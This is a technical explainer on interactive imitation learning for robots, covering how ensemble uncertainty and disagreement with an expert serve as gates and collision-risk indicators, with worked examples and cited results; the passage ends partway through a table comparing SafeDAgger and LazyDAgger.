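# Estimating the collision risk of a learned robot policy from its uncertainty and its disagreement with an expert

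## How a robot learns from demonstrations and when it asks for help

Imitation learning trains a robot by fitting its behaviour to a person's demonstrations of a task. It suits jobs that are easy to show and hard to program, such as assembly. *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* (Oh and Matsubara, 2024) used it to teach a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, to thread a ring onto a peg without bumping a second peg nearby. The ring had 2 mm to spare. A person demonstrated the task by moving a hand-held ring, which the arm followed. The arm then had to do the task alone, from starting positions that varied by up to 2 cm in each direction. If the ring is 3 mm too far to the left on the way down, the arm should stop or hand control to a person before the ring touches the peg. To do that, it has to predict the contact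 from the measurements it has at that moment.

### From demonstrations to a policy

A robot's *policy* is the function that turns its observations into its next action. In the ring task, the observation is twelve numbers (six joint angles, plus three coordinates each for the arm and the peg) and the action is a velocity in three directions. The policy imitates an *expert*, who can also take over from it. The expert is usually a person, but in simulation researchers often substitute a hand-written controller, which doesn't tire and can use information the robot's sensors don't provide. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a policy to steer a simulated racing car from camera images by imitating a controller that read the true state of the road from the simulator.

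The simplest way to get a policy out of demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. Record $N$ pairs of an observation $o_n$ and the expert's action $a_n^*$, then adjust the policy $\pi$ until its actions differ as little as possible from the expert's, typically by minimising the average squared error:

$$L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi(o_n)-a_n^*\right\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary curve fitting. The formula has no term for pegs or walls, so a velocity error of 5 mm per second adds the same amount to the sum whether the ring is in open air or almost touching the peg. The method is old, but *Pixel* (2026), which presents a mobile robot with arms, still describes it as widely used. Vision-language-action models are large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. They also depend on expert demonstrations when engineers adapt them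 to a particular robot or task, according to *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025).

A cloned policy never copies the expert perfectly, and its errors compound. If the policy moves the ring slightly too far left, the next observation is slightly unlike any that the expert produced. The policy has less relevant training data there, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the ring drifts further. This mismatch between the training data and the states the robot meets in use is called *covariate shift*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. Using skilled demonstrators doesn't solve the problem because, as Zhang and Cho point out, a good driver avoids the states that tend to lead to a crash, so the demonstrations contain the least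 data about the states where the policy most needs guidance.

A video game gives the clearest example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from well back. The trained policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle instead, in a position for which it had no example, and it stayed there. Recording more of the planner's games made no difference, because the planner never stood there either. The same researchers also cloned a human player's steering in a kart-racing game. Extra laps looked much like the first ones, and the kart kept falling off the track. (In the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.)

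Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's actions in the states where the policy actually ends up. The loop runs like this:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Get from the expert, for each of those states, the action the expert would take there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train a fresh policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

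After a fixed number of rounds, the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in validation. In a common variant, the expert also takes some of the actions in step 2. At each moment, the robot randomly executes either the expert's action or the policy's, and the probability of using the expert's falls from round to round. For the kart, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the theory behind the loop assumes some policy can fit the expert well in the states the robot visits.

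Falling off the track did no harm in that game, because the software put the kart back in the middle. A robot arm has no such reset when a half-trained policy controls it in step 2, and a ring that is off course by a few millimetres hits the peg.

Step 3 is also harder than it looks when the expert is a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feedback. If the car ignores the driver's input, or obeys it only at random, the controls feel sluggish and the driver's answers get worse. They suspect this is why DAgger became unstable in the later rounds of their driving simulations, when the human had a smaller share of control. A programmed expert has the opposite problem of acting on information that the policy lacks. *VLX-Go* (2026) trains a robot to follow a person, using an expert program that has everyone's true position. The program keeps issuing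 confident pursuit commands even when the person is out of the camera's view, so the training discards many of its answers. It keeps, for instance, those from shortly after the robot loses sight of someone it had in view for at least a second.

### Who decides when the expert takes over

DAgger was the starting point for *interactive imitation learning*, in which the robot runs its own policy and an expert corrects it in the states it reaches. Many later versions drop the coin toss and give the expert full control for a stretch at a time. They need a *gate*, a rule that decides at each step whether the policy or the expert controls the robot. If $g=1$ means that the expert is in control and $g=0$ means that the policy is, the robot executes

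$$a = g\,a_{\text{expert}} + (1-g)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

and the whole design question is how to set $g$.

In a *human-gated* system, the expert decides when to take over. Kelly and colleagues had an expert watch the policy drive a real car on a two-lane road among simulated parked vehicles. The expert turned the steering wheel to take over, brought the car back to safety, and pressed a button to return control. Only those recoveries went into the training data. The expert gives better examples because their control is uninterrupted, but safety depends on them noticing danger in time. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit settings where the expert can't react quickly. Threading the ring may be one of those settings, since an arm moving at 20 mm per second covers 2 mm in a tenth of a second, before a person can react.

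Human gating also requires someone to watch continuously, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* becomes impractical once a few people supervise a large number of robots. In a *robot-gated* system, the robot's software computes a number at each step and calls the person only when that number crosses a threshold. In the simple version that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the robot estimates the policy's confidence in the current state and requests a demonstration if that confidence falls below a fixed limit. Calling too often also burdens the supervisor. Hoque and colleagues measure this burden as the number of handovers multiplied by the sum of the delay per handover and the number of actions the person then performs. *BlenDAgger* (2026) removes the gate and blends the person's corrections with the policy's own actions, but this puts a person back at the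 controls.

A robot-gated system depends on how well its estimate shows when the robot needs help. According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), established methods such as EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger use the variance of proposed actions to estimate uncertainty, and assume that the expert should step in where uncertainty is high. This assumption is reasonable when the robot is somewhere unfamiliar, but much less obviously so when it is doing something familiar very close to an obstacle.

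### Collision risk and the numbers that stand in for it

What one would really like the gate to use is the *collision risk*: the probability that the robot makes unwanted contact within a stated time if its policy stays in control. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, work with a probability of this kind in motion planning. For a horizon from 0 to $T$ it is

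$$P\big(x(t)\notin X_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for some}\ t\in[0,T]\big)$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $X_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of acceptable states. For the ring, those are the positions in which it touches nothing it shouldn't.

The probability of contact depends on the time horizon. The same descending ring might have almost no chance of contact in the next tenth of a second and a high chance over the next two seconds. Frey and colleagues explain why adding up the probabilities of contact at each step can give the wrong risk for the whole period. If one run in ten ends with the ring jammed against the peg for five steps, the probability of contact is 0.1 at each of those steps, so the sum is 0.5, while the true risk is 0.1. If the steps are too far apart, the sum can instead be too low, because it leaves out contact that happens between steps. *On Blocking Collisions between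 People, Objects and other Robots* (2018) likewise separates the probability at an instant from the probability accumulated over time, and uses the accumulated probability to find the earliest moment at which the chance of a collision passes a chosen limit. A gate could use this estimate to start a handover early enough, since handovers take time.

Calculations like these need a description of how the robot moves and where the obstacles are. A robot trained by imitation often has neither, so designers use a *risk indicator*, a number computed while the robot runs that is meant to rise before something goes wrong. The indicator is usually the policy's uncertainty or its disagreement with the expert, which is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's in the same state. Neither is a probability. For example, the "doubt" that Kelly and colleagues compute is the spread among the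 actions that several separately trained networks propose, and nothing guarantees that twice the doubt means twice the chance of a crash. An indicator is useful if it rises in time before collisions and stays low in runs that would have ended well.

It is hard to check how well an alarm predicts collisions. Collision risk is defined for a policy that stays in control, but an alarm ends the policy's control, and nobody can then observe whether it would have collided. A clean test lets the policy run to the end without intervention and compares the indicator with the outcome afterwards, which is easy to do in simulation. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) used 200 such runs on each of four simulated household-style tasks, keeping 150 per task for evaluation. Its gate uses a general-purpose model to estimate task progress from video, and calls for help when progress drops suddenly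 or stalls. The gate's best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on every task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the gate and the share of successful runs that did not.

That is a strong result about task failure, but task failure is different from collision. A robot can fail without hitting anything, for instance by repeatedly missing its grasp, and it can succeed despite contact, as when a ring scrapes the peg and then slides on. Progress also tends to drop after the mishap, for instance once the object has slipped from the gripper, which is soon enough to collect a correction but possibly too late to prevent contact.

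The word "risk" can refer to either task failure or collision. ThriftyDAgger defines a state's risk as one minus the estimated, time-discounted chance of reaching the goal, regardless of contact. Oh and Matsubara study collisions, but they counted a run of their simulated ring task as failed only if it ran out of time, even if the ring had touched something on the way. In their other simulation, which steers a small disc through narrow gaps, touching a wall did count as failure. Kelly and colleagues reported collisions and departures from the road as separate rates per metre, and *VLX-Go* also reports success and collision separately. Separate results are far more useful for judging a collision alarm.

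### Uncertainty, clearance and the environment model

A policy's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data. When the policy has few demonstrations near its present state, many different functions fit the data equally well but propose different actions there. More demonstrations reduce this uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation in the behaviour itself, which remains however many demonstrations are collected. For example, someone carrying a ring across an open table takes a slightly different line at a slightly different speed each time. Oh and Matsubara note that this variation in people's speed grows with the size of the movements they command. A gate that didn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty would tend to call for help over the open table, where all of those lines are harmless. Robot-gated systems are meant to measure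 epistemic uncertainty.

Even a perfect estimate of the policy's uncertainty describes the training data, whereas a collision depends on geometry. *Clearance* is the free distance between the robot, or whatever it holds, and the nearest obstacle. *Required precision* is how small the robot's error must be in a given state to avoid contact, and it rises as clearance shrinks. When a robot lowers a ring onto a peg, a sideways error of 5 mm is harmless 20 cm above the peg but causes contact once the ring has only 2 mm of clearance. Hoque and colleagues give the everyday examples of bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours.

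To calculate either quantity directly, a robot needs an *environment model*, which is its information about the position and shape of the things around it and its own position among them. In the ring experiment, the policy's twelve inputs gave the positions of the arm and the target peg, but not the width of the ring or the location of the second peg. The experimenters tracked the obstacles with motion-capture cameras to detect collisions and score the runs, but nobody could have calculated the 2 mm from the measurements the policy received.

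## Measuring how unsure the policy is about the state it is in

The most common way to estimate a policy's uncertainty is to train it several times and measure how much the resulting networks' actions differ. Researchers call this group of networks an *ensemble*. The networks have the same structure and learn from the same demonstrations, but each starts training from different random values. In states that resemble the demonstrations, training pushes every network towards the expert's action, so they all output nearly the same action. In other states, the demonstrations don't determine the action, so each network's output depends more on its random starting values. A wide spread of actions is therefore a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

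### The variance of an ensemble

Suppose that five networks have learned the ring task, and that in one state they propose sideways velocities of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 mm per second. If there are $M$ networks, $a_m$ is the proposal of network $m$ and $\bar a$ is the mean proposal, the variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(a_m-\bar a)^2$$

The mean here is 10, the deviations from it are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2, so the variance is 2/5 = 0.4. In another state the same networks propose 4, 16, 10, 7 and 13. The mean is again 10, but the squared deviations add up to 90, so the variance is 18. The robot executes the mean, so the arm moves the same way in both states, and someone watching it couldn't tell that the velocity in the second state is close to a guess.

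An action usually has several components. Kelly and colleagues, whose driving policy outputs a steering angle and a speed, compute the variance of each component and take the length of the resulting vector:

$$d=\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2)^2+(\sigma_2^2)^2}$$

If the two variances are 18 and 0.4, $d$ is just over 18. A wide spread in one component is enough to raise it.

Ordinary variation in the expert's behaviour, such as the slightly different lines that people take across an open table, mostly doesn't affect the ensemble's variance. A network that minimises squared error learns roughly the average line, and with enough demonstrations all the networks learn the same average. But if the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average is straight ahead. Every network can learn this average, so the variance stays low while the robot heads for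 the obstacle. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which uses ensemble variance as a gate, assumes that the expert mostly has one way of acting in each state.

Menda and colleagues also tested on a toy problem whether the spread is widest where data are missing. They gave several methods eight points on a wavy curve and had each predict the rest. The benchmark was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty at every point between the data but becomes very slow on large datasets. Ten networks trained on squared error produced a similar pattern of uncertainty, narrow at the eight points and wide between them. The comparison was made by eye after all the uncertainties had been rescaled to the same total, so it supports the shape of the estimate but does not show whether its size is right.

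The size of the estimated uncertainty can be badly wrong, even when it ranks errors well. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, with five output heads in place of five separate networks. The spread between the heads ranked the errors almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. But the true outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with the expected 68%. That network is a simulator and not a policy, but the same caution applies to the ring. A variance of 18 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.2 mm per second, but this does not show that the policy's velocity is probably within 4.2 mm per second of the right one. The variance is useful for comparing states, but using it as an alarm requires a threshold based on experience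 with the particular policy.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of networks. An alternative that needs less computing is *dropout*, which runs a single network many times, randomly switching off different parts each time, so that its answers vary. *Introspective Visuomotor Control* (Hung, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used 50 such runs per step on a simulated arm that worked from camera images. Only the last layers needed repeating, so the time per step rose from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds. Over 800 trials, the arm succeeded less often when the highest uncertainty in the trial was greater. When the arm responded to high uncertainty by backing up towards a position where uncertainty had been lower, its success rate in picking up and placing a cube rose from 69% to 82%. Some of that gain came from doing something different, since a random movement at the same moment raised the rate to 74%.

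Hung and colleagues noticed that the variance shrinks as an arm approaches an object, because the arm slows down and all the proposed velocities become small. Dividing the five widely spread proposals from the ring example by ten gives 0.4, 1.6, 1.0, 0.7 and 1.3 mm per second. The networks differ just as much in relative terms, but the variance is now 0.18, which is lower than in the state where they nearly agreed, so a gate with a fixed threshold would not trigger. This matters for collisions because, in assembly, the slow part of the movement is often the part with the least clearance. Hung and colleagues therefore split each proposed movement into a speed and a direction and weighted the two separately, so that differences in direction still count when the arm is moving slowly.

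### From unfamiliar to dangerous

So far the variance measures only how well the demonstrations cover a state. Menda and colleagues give an argument for treating it as a measure of danger too, and set out the steps:

1. Experts prefer paths that avoid failure and seldom go near a failure state. A state unlike any in the demonstrations is therefore probably closer to failure.
2. Ensemble variance is high in such states, so it can stand in for closeness to failure when the robot has no model of its surroundings.
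3. To keep the probability of failure down, the action that the robot executes must stay within some distance of the expert's action.
4. That distance should be smaller when failure is near.
5. The robot should therefore tolerate less disagreement with the expert as the variance rises.

In driving, unfamiliar states tend to be dangerous. People keep to the middle of the lane, so their demonstrations don't cover the dangerous state of a car that has drifted to within half a metre of a wall. Kelly and colleagues add that the policy will probably act badly in unfamiliar states, whatever the surroundings.

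Nearly everything depends on step 1, which is a claim about how experts behave, so improving the networks cannot make it true. It can fail by causing false alarms, since an empty stretch of table that no demonstrator crossed is unfamiliar but safe. The more dangerous failure is that a familiar state can be risky, because some tasks have bottleneck states where the expert must regularly pass close to failure, as Menda and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper.

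Their gate follows from steps 3 to 5. Let $a^*$ be the expert's action. The policy keeps control only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\lVert \bar a-a^*\rVert^2\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\le\chi$$

The expert takes over if either the policy's variance or the squared difference between the two actions exceeds its limit. Suppose the limit on the squared difference, $\tau$, is 9 and the limit on the variance, $\chi$, is 1. In the first ring state, the variance is 0.4, which is below its limit. If the expert would move at 12 mm per second, the squared difference from the policy's 10 is 4, and the policy stays in control. If the expert would move at 15, the squared difference is 25, and the expert takes over. In the second state, the variance of 18 exceeds its limit, so the expert takes over and there is no need to compare actions.

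Strictly, under step 5 the limit on disagreement should tighten gradually as the variance rises, but Menda and colleagues chose fixed limits on disagreement and variance because users can interpret them more easily. With only the disagreement limit, the rule is the one used in SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's method. A robot working alone would use only the variance limit, which requires no expert until the moment of handover.

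### The pendulum and the runner

Menda and colleagues compared the two rules in simulation, first on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, so they could plot every state in two dimensions and see where each rule let the policy act. The expert was a control formula with limited torque. From some states the motor is too weak to bring the rod back upright, and reaching one of those states counted as failure. The policy was an ensemble of ten networks.

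To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds in each round of training so that both rules let the policy act in the same fraction of all the states on the map, and they increased that fraction as the policy improved. The variance rule let the policy act around the states in the training data. The disagreement rule let it act in states scattered across the map, including dangerous regions far from any data, because a badly fitted curve still crosses the correct one in some places. Where the curves cross, the policy's action equals the expert's, so the rule gives the policy control, although its actions in neighbouring states may be quite wrong.

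The variance rule also produced better training data. The policy carried the rod to the edge of the states covered by its training data, where the expert took over. The next round of training then included the expert's actions from just beyond that edge. Under the disagreement rule, the policy seldom left the expert's usual path, so the new data added little.

In a second comparison, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, as someone with a real robot would have to. They ran six rounds of training and repeated the experiment 30 times. The variance rule had no failures. The disagreement rule had some at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed learning. However, at these settings the disagreement rule let the policy act in a region many times larger than the variance rule did. A rule that gives the policy less control will tend to have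 fewer failures whatever it measures, so this result is not decisive. The comparison with equal budgets avoids this problem, but its evidence is mainly a set of maps from three rounds of training.

The second task was HalfCheetah, a standard simulation of a two-legged runner in a vertical plane. It has 18 observations and six actions, and the score depends on the distance covered. The expert was a policy that had learned to run by trial and error, and the ensemble had five networks. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and ran each setting 100 times, with seven rounds of training per run. They recorded how well the policy ran alone and how well the policy and expert ran together during training. For the same loss in the joint score, the variance rule trained a better policy than the other rule did. Using both rules together was always more cautious, and at one of the five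 settings it also trained a slightly better policy than the variance rule alone.

Menda and colleagues say they had no strict measure of safety in HalfCheetah, so they treated a high joint score as a sign that the runner was avoiding bad states. They also say that the pendulum satisfies their assumptions about risk. The two tests are good evidence that ensemble variance can identify unfamiliar states, and that it is a better gate than disagreement with the expert when unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. But neither the runner nor the pendulum has anything to hit, so the tests don't show whether variance rises before a collision.

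### A threshold learned from human drivers

Menda and colleagues offered no method for choosing the thresholds in EnsembleDAgger. For HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues derived an uncertainty threshold from driving experiments in which a human could take over from the policy. Each time the human took the wheel, the software logged the ensemble's uncertainty. They set the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log, leaving out the earlier entries because those came from partly trained policies, which resemble the final one less.

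If the log had twelve entries and the last three were 0.20, 0.35 and 0.35, the threshold would be 0.30. One of those three takeovers happened at an uncertainty of 0.20, so a gate with this threshold would not yet have triggered when the human took over. This happens whenever the averaged entries differ, because at least one must be below the average. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to divide states into two groups, rather than as a gate. The *permitted set* contains the states whose uncertainty is at or below the threshold.

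They then started the trained policy in simulated states of both kinds and let it drive among parked cars. The starting headings and speeds came from the same limited ranges.

| Start | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.6 s |
| Outside the permitted set | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were about 12 times as frequent from unfamiliar starts. Unlike the pendulum and runner results, this is direct evidence about collisions, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously.

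The starting positions ranged up to 6 m either side of the median, while the two lanes extended only 3 m either side, so the range seems to have included places off the road. A much simpler alarm could have flagged those.

The other is what the policy could observe. Its inputs included the distance to the nearest parked car ahead in each lane and the distances to the edges of its own lane. People seldom drive right up to a parked car, so a very short distance is an unfamiliar input and can raise the ensemble's variance. The result supports using variance as a collision alarm for a policy whose inputs include its distance to obstacles. It gives little reason to expect the same from the ring policy, which has no input for the second peg.

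Kelly and colleagues also used a policy trained on the real car to map the road around it. They marked each point as safe or unsafe according to the ensemble's uncertainty, then compared the map with the places that were off the road or inside a parked car. Over 40 random arrangements of cars, the learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they examined. In the example they show, though, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous places look safe, and lowering it marked too much of the free road as dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a gate based on a policy's own uncertainty needs recalibrating whenever further training changes the policy, which happens every round in interactive imitation learning.

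### Tests against collisions since 2025

EnsembleDAgger and HG-DAgger date from 2018, and ensembles are still in regular use. *DISEIL* (2026) compares a new method of interactive imitation learning with five established ones, including EnsembleDAgger. For vision-language-action models, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that an ensemble score tracked task success more closely than six alternatives in an earlier evaluation, and it looks for a way to get similar estimates from a single model with less computation. Ensemble disagreement is therefore still competitive as a predictor of task failure, but its record with collisions is much weaker.

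Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful recent test in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They studied driving networks that take in camera images and output a path for the next three seconds. They trained ensembles of five for two of these planners, UniAD and VAD, and ran them on recordings of real traffic. A plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within 1 m of another road user, which about 8% of the plans did. The uncertainty score was the variance of the planned position at the end of the three seconds.

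They measured success by the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen plan without one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect indicator gives 100%. From the same five networks they also computed scores based on the predicted positions of the other road users:

| Score from the five networks | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
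| Variance of the planned end position | 59.9% | 62.7% |
| Smallest predicted clearance, reduced where the networks differ | 78.0% | 74.8% |
| Share of networks whose plan conflicts with a predicted road user | 81.5% | 70.0% |

The variance was only slightly better than chance. The networks' outputs contained more information about collisions than the variance captured, because the clearance scores were able to extract it. Variance can be large when there is no danger, such as when a planner's predictions for three seconds ahead range from 20 to 30 m down an empty road, and it can be small when the planned path passes too close to a cyclist. Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble's variance on the recordings, with 64.0% for UniAD, but in simulated emergencies it fell to 50.4%, which is no better than chance.

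Some features of the test put the variance at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues retrained only the later parts of each planner and kept the parts that detect other road users fixed. If those parts fail to detect a cyclist, all five networks plan as though the cyclist weren't there, and the variance can't reveal the mistake. Five planners trained separately from scratch might differ in more useful ways. The clearance scores also had an advantage because they used the same 1 m margin that defined a collision. And these planners learn partly from a penalty for plans that come too close to others, so they don't learn purely by imitation. None of this seems likely to account for a gap of 12 to 22 percentage points, but a fairer ensemble could well narrow it.

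*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 moments of highest uncertainty in a long simulated drive. The car was interacting with other road users in 83 of them, so uncertainty did tend to rise in demanding traffic. Only seven involved a collision, and another nine involved unsafe behaviour such as cutting into traffic. Seventeen had no apparent cause. An emergency brake triggered by this signal would mostly brake unnecessarily. The count also leaves out any collisions at low uncertainty, which a safety engineer would most want to know about.

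Robots that follow written directions through a building show a similar pattern. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested several scores taken from the outputs of these robots' policies, a broader group than ensemble variance, and found AUROCs between 0.301 and 0.673. A value well below 0.5 means the score tended to be lower before collisions than at other times. Whether scores were higher or lower before collisions varied from one policy to another, so no single rule would work for all. Scores based on measured depth reached AUROCs of 0.759 to 0.832 on one set of routes.

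Evidence from a real robot arm is more favourable, though there is very little of it. In *MoE-DAgger*, Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an arm push a cube on the lower or upper shelf of a rigid fixture. They recorded 100 trials without intervening, so that they knew how each one ended, and afterwards computed what an ensemble of three networks would have signalled. Seven trials ended in a collision. With the threshold set so that half of all trials raised an alarm, the first alarm came in time for six of the seven. Choosing half of the trials at random would include six or more of the collisions only about 6% of the time. At this threshold, the ensemble also raised an alarm in nine of the 35 trials that ended well. With alarms in 30% of trials, it caught four of the collisions. Seven collisions are too few for a firm conclusion, and an alarm counted as in time might still have left a person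 too little time to prevent the contact.

Heo and colleagues also measured how useful the alarms were for training. Before any corrections, the policy collided in 12% of trials on the lower shelf and 18% on the upper one. A person then supplied about two minutes of corrections per task at moments chosen by the ensemble, and after retraining the collision rates fell to 0% and 2% over 50 trials each. When the same amount of time was spent on extra demonstrations from the start of the task instead, the rates were 10% and 18%. An ensemble can evidently be good at identifying where a policy needs more data even if it doesn't reliably predict whether the next movement will end in contact.

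*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) trained up to 15 networks on simulated chemistry laboratory tasks and handed control to a hand-written backup program when the variance across the networks stayed high for several steps. With five networks, success in picking up and placing an object rose from 64% to 98%. In the hardest task, inserting a vial into a rack, success rose from 42% to 68% with 15 networks. A reliable backup would raise success somewhat even if the handovers came at random, but the variance did separate failed runs from successful ones fairly well.

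The vial task also has the tightest fit, and there the variance was highest towards the end, when the robot had to line the vial up with the rack. Uncertainty can therefore rise where precision matters, but it did not do so reliably enough. Sometimes the robot left a vial slightly out of place in the rack and the variance never crossed the threshold. Jones and colleagues counted dropped objects and tilts of more than 45 degrees as safety violations, and in this task handing control to the backup did not reduce them as it had in the other tasks. The violations usually happened because the robot released the vial at a slight angle and it toppled out of the rack, after which the backup program could do nothing.

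## How far the policy's action is from the expert's

An ensemble compares a policy with near-copies of itself, so a mistake that all the copies share does not raise the variance. Expert disagreement compares the policy with the person or program it imitates. If the policy's action for an observation $o$ is $\pi(o)$ and the expert's is $a^*$, the disagreement is usually the squared distance between them:

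$$D=\lVert \pi(o)-a^*\rVert^2$$

Behaviour cloning minimises the average of this quantity over the demonstrations, whereas a gate uses its value in a single state. Suppose the ring policy proposes moving at 10 mm per second sideways and 20 downwards, and the expert would move at 13 sideways and 16 downwards. The differences are 3 and 4, so the disagreement is 3² + 4² = 25.

### Measured and predicted disagreement

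*Measured disagreement* takes $a^*$ to be the action that the expert actually gives at that moment. This is easy in simulation, where the expert can be a program that computes an action at every step. A human expert would have to operate the controls the whole time, and could therefore stop the robot directly.

*Predicted disagreement* is an estimate from a second network, trained on earlier states where the policy's and the expert's actions are both known. It doesn't need an expert while the robot runs, so the robot can use it to call someone who isn't watching. But because the estimate is also learned, it can be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as the policy.

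Zhang and Cho built SafeDAgger around predicted disagreement. They call the second network a safety policy, and they trained it in three steps:

1. Let the expert drive and record extra camera images, so that the second network doesn't learn only from images that the driving policy has already fitted.
2. Label each image 1 ("safe") if the squared difference between the policy's steering and the expert's is at most a threshold $\tau$, and 0 ("unsafe") if it is larger.
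3. Train the second network to predict the label from the features that the driving policy computes internally.

The third step minimises the *cross-entropy*, where $y_n$ is the label of image $n$ and $p_n$ is the network's probability that the image is safe:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big]$$

Training penalises confident mistakes most. An unsafe image adds $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3, to the sum if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of being safe, but only about 0.1 if the network gives it a probability of 0.1.

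"Safe" here means only that the policy steers much as the expert would. Steering ran from −1 to 1, and the threshold on the squared difference was 0.0025, so an image counted as unsafe if the policy's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05, a fortieth of the full range. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold without considering crashes, because it made roughly a fifth (22.3%) of the first training images unsafe. Choosing it the same way for a much better policy would give a smaller threshold, and about a fifth of that policy's images would still count as unsafe.

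### SafeDAgger on the track

The tests used three tracks absent from the training data, with and without other cars. A run ended after three laps or when the car left the track, and the simulator added damage whenever the car hit another one. The cloned policy drove poorly on its own. When the safety policy could hand control to the expert, the car completed all three laps without collision damage, and the expert drove only 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic.

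SafeDAgger also used the safety policy to choose training data, keeping only the images that the safety policy marked as unsafe. After three rounds, the driving policy no longer needed the expert to complete the test, and it had improved much faster than a policy trained by ordinary DAgger on the same number of new images. In another run, Zhang and Cho trained the safety policy to predict disagreement one second in advance and saw a similar trend.

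These are good results, although a comparison with handovers at random moments would have shown how much of the improvement came from the timing. The larger problem for a collision alarm is that Zhang and Cho computed the disagreement from the steering angle alone, even though the driving policy also output whether to brake.

The expert braked when there was a slower car ahead and no free lane beside it. Suppose a car has stopped in a straight lane and both neighbouring lanes are full. The expert and the policy both hold the wheel straight, but only the expert brakes. Their steering matches, so their disagreement is zero and the image gets the label "safe", even though the policy drives into the stopped car.

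The car still avoided damage in traffic, probably because the network responded to other cars. In the example images that Zhang and Cho sorted by the safety policy's output, it seemed to respond both to other cars and to the entrances of sharp bends. Other cars often made the expert change lanes, so steering disagreement was probably common in traffic, and the alarm would then have covered some of the braking cases too. The labels don't guarantee that steering disagreement and braking will coincide on another road.

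If the distance included the brake signal, which was either 0 or 1, any disagreement about it would give a squared difference of 1, which is 400 times the threshold. Even a brief, harmless difference in braking would trigger a handover. Combining millimetres and degrees in one distance for a robot arm raises the same difficulty. The designer must decide how many degrees of wrist rotation are as bad as a millimetre of sideways movement, and the right answer depends on what is nearby.

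### Taking control and giving it back

SafeDAgger uses predicted disagreement at every step, even when the expert is already in control. If the prediction hovers around the threshold, control passes back and forth between the policy and the expert. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changes the rule for returning control to the policy. It uses measured disagreement instead of a prediction, since the expert's actions are available while the expert is in control. It also returns control only when the disagreement falls below a second, lower threshold, so small fluctuations around one threshold don't cause constant switching.

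For the ring, the gate might hand control to the expert when it predicts a disagreement above 25 and return control when the measured disagreement falls below 5. If the measured values after the takeover are 30, 22, 12 and 4, a single threshold of 25 would return control at the second step, while the policy's action is still far from the expert's. The lower threshold keeps the expert in control until the fourth step.

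In simulations of three walking and running robots, this cut the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger, an average of 60%. But each intervention lasted longer, so for the four-legged robot, the total burden on the expert was lower only if each switch took more time than 7.6 of the expert's actions.

Hoque and colleagues then tested both rules on a real two-armed robot with a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line up its corners and fold it into a triangle. Each method had ten trials:

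| Method | Successful trials | Switches of control | Human actions | Trials that failed for lack of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 0 | none | none | does not apply |
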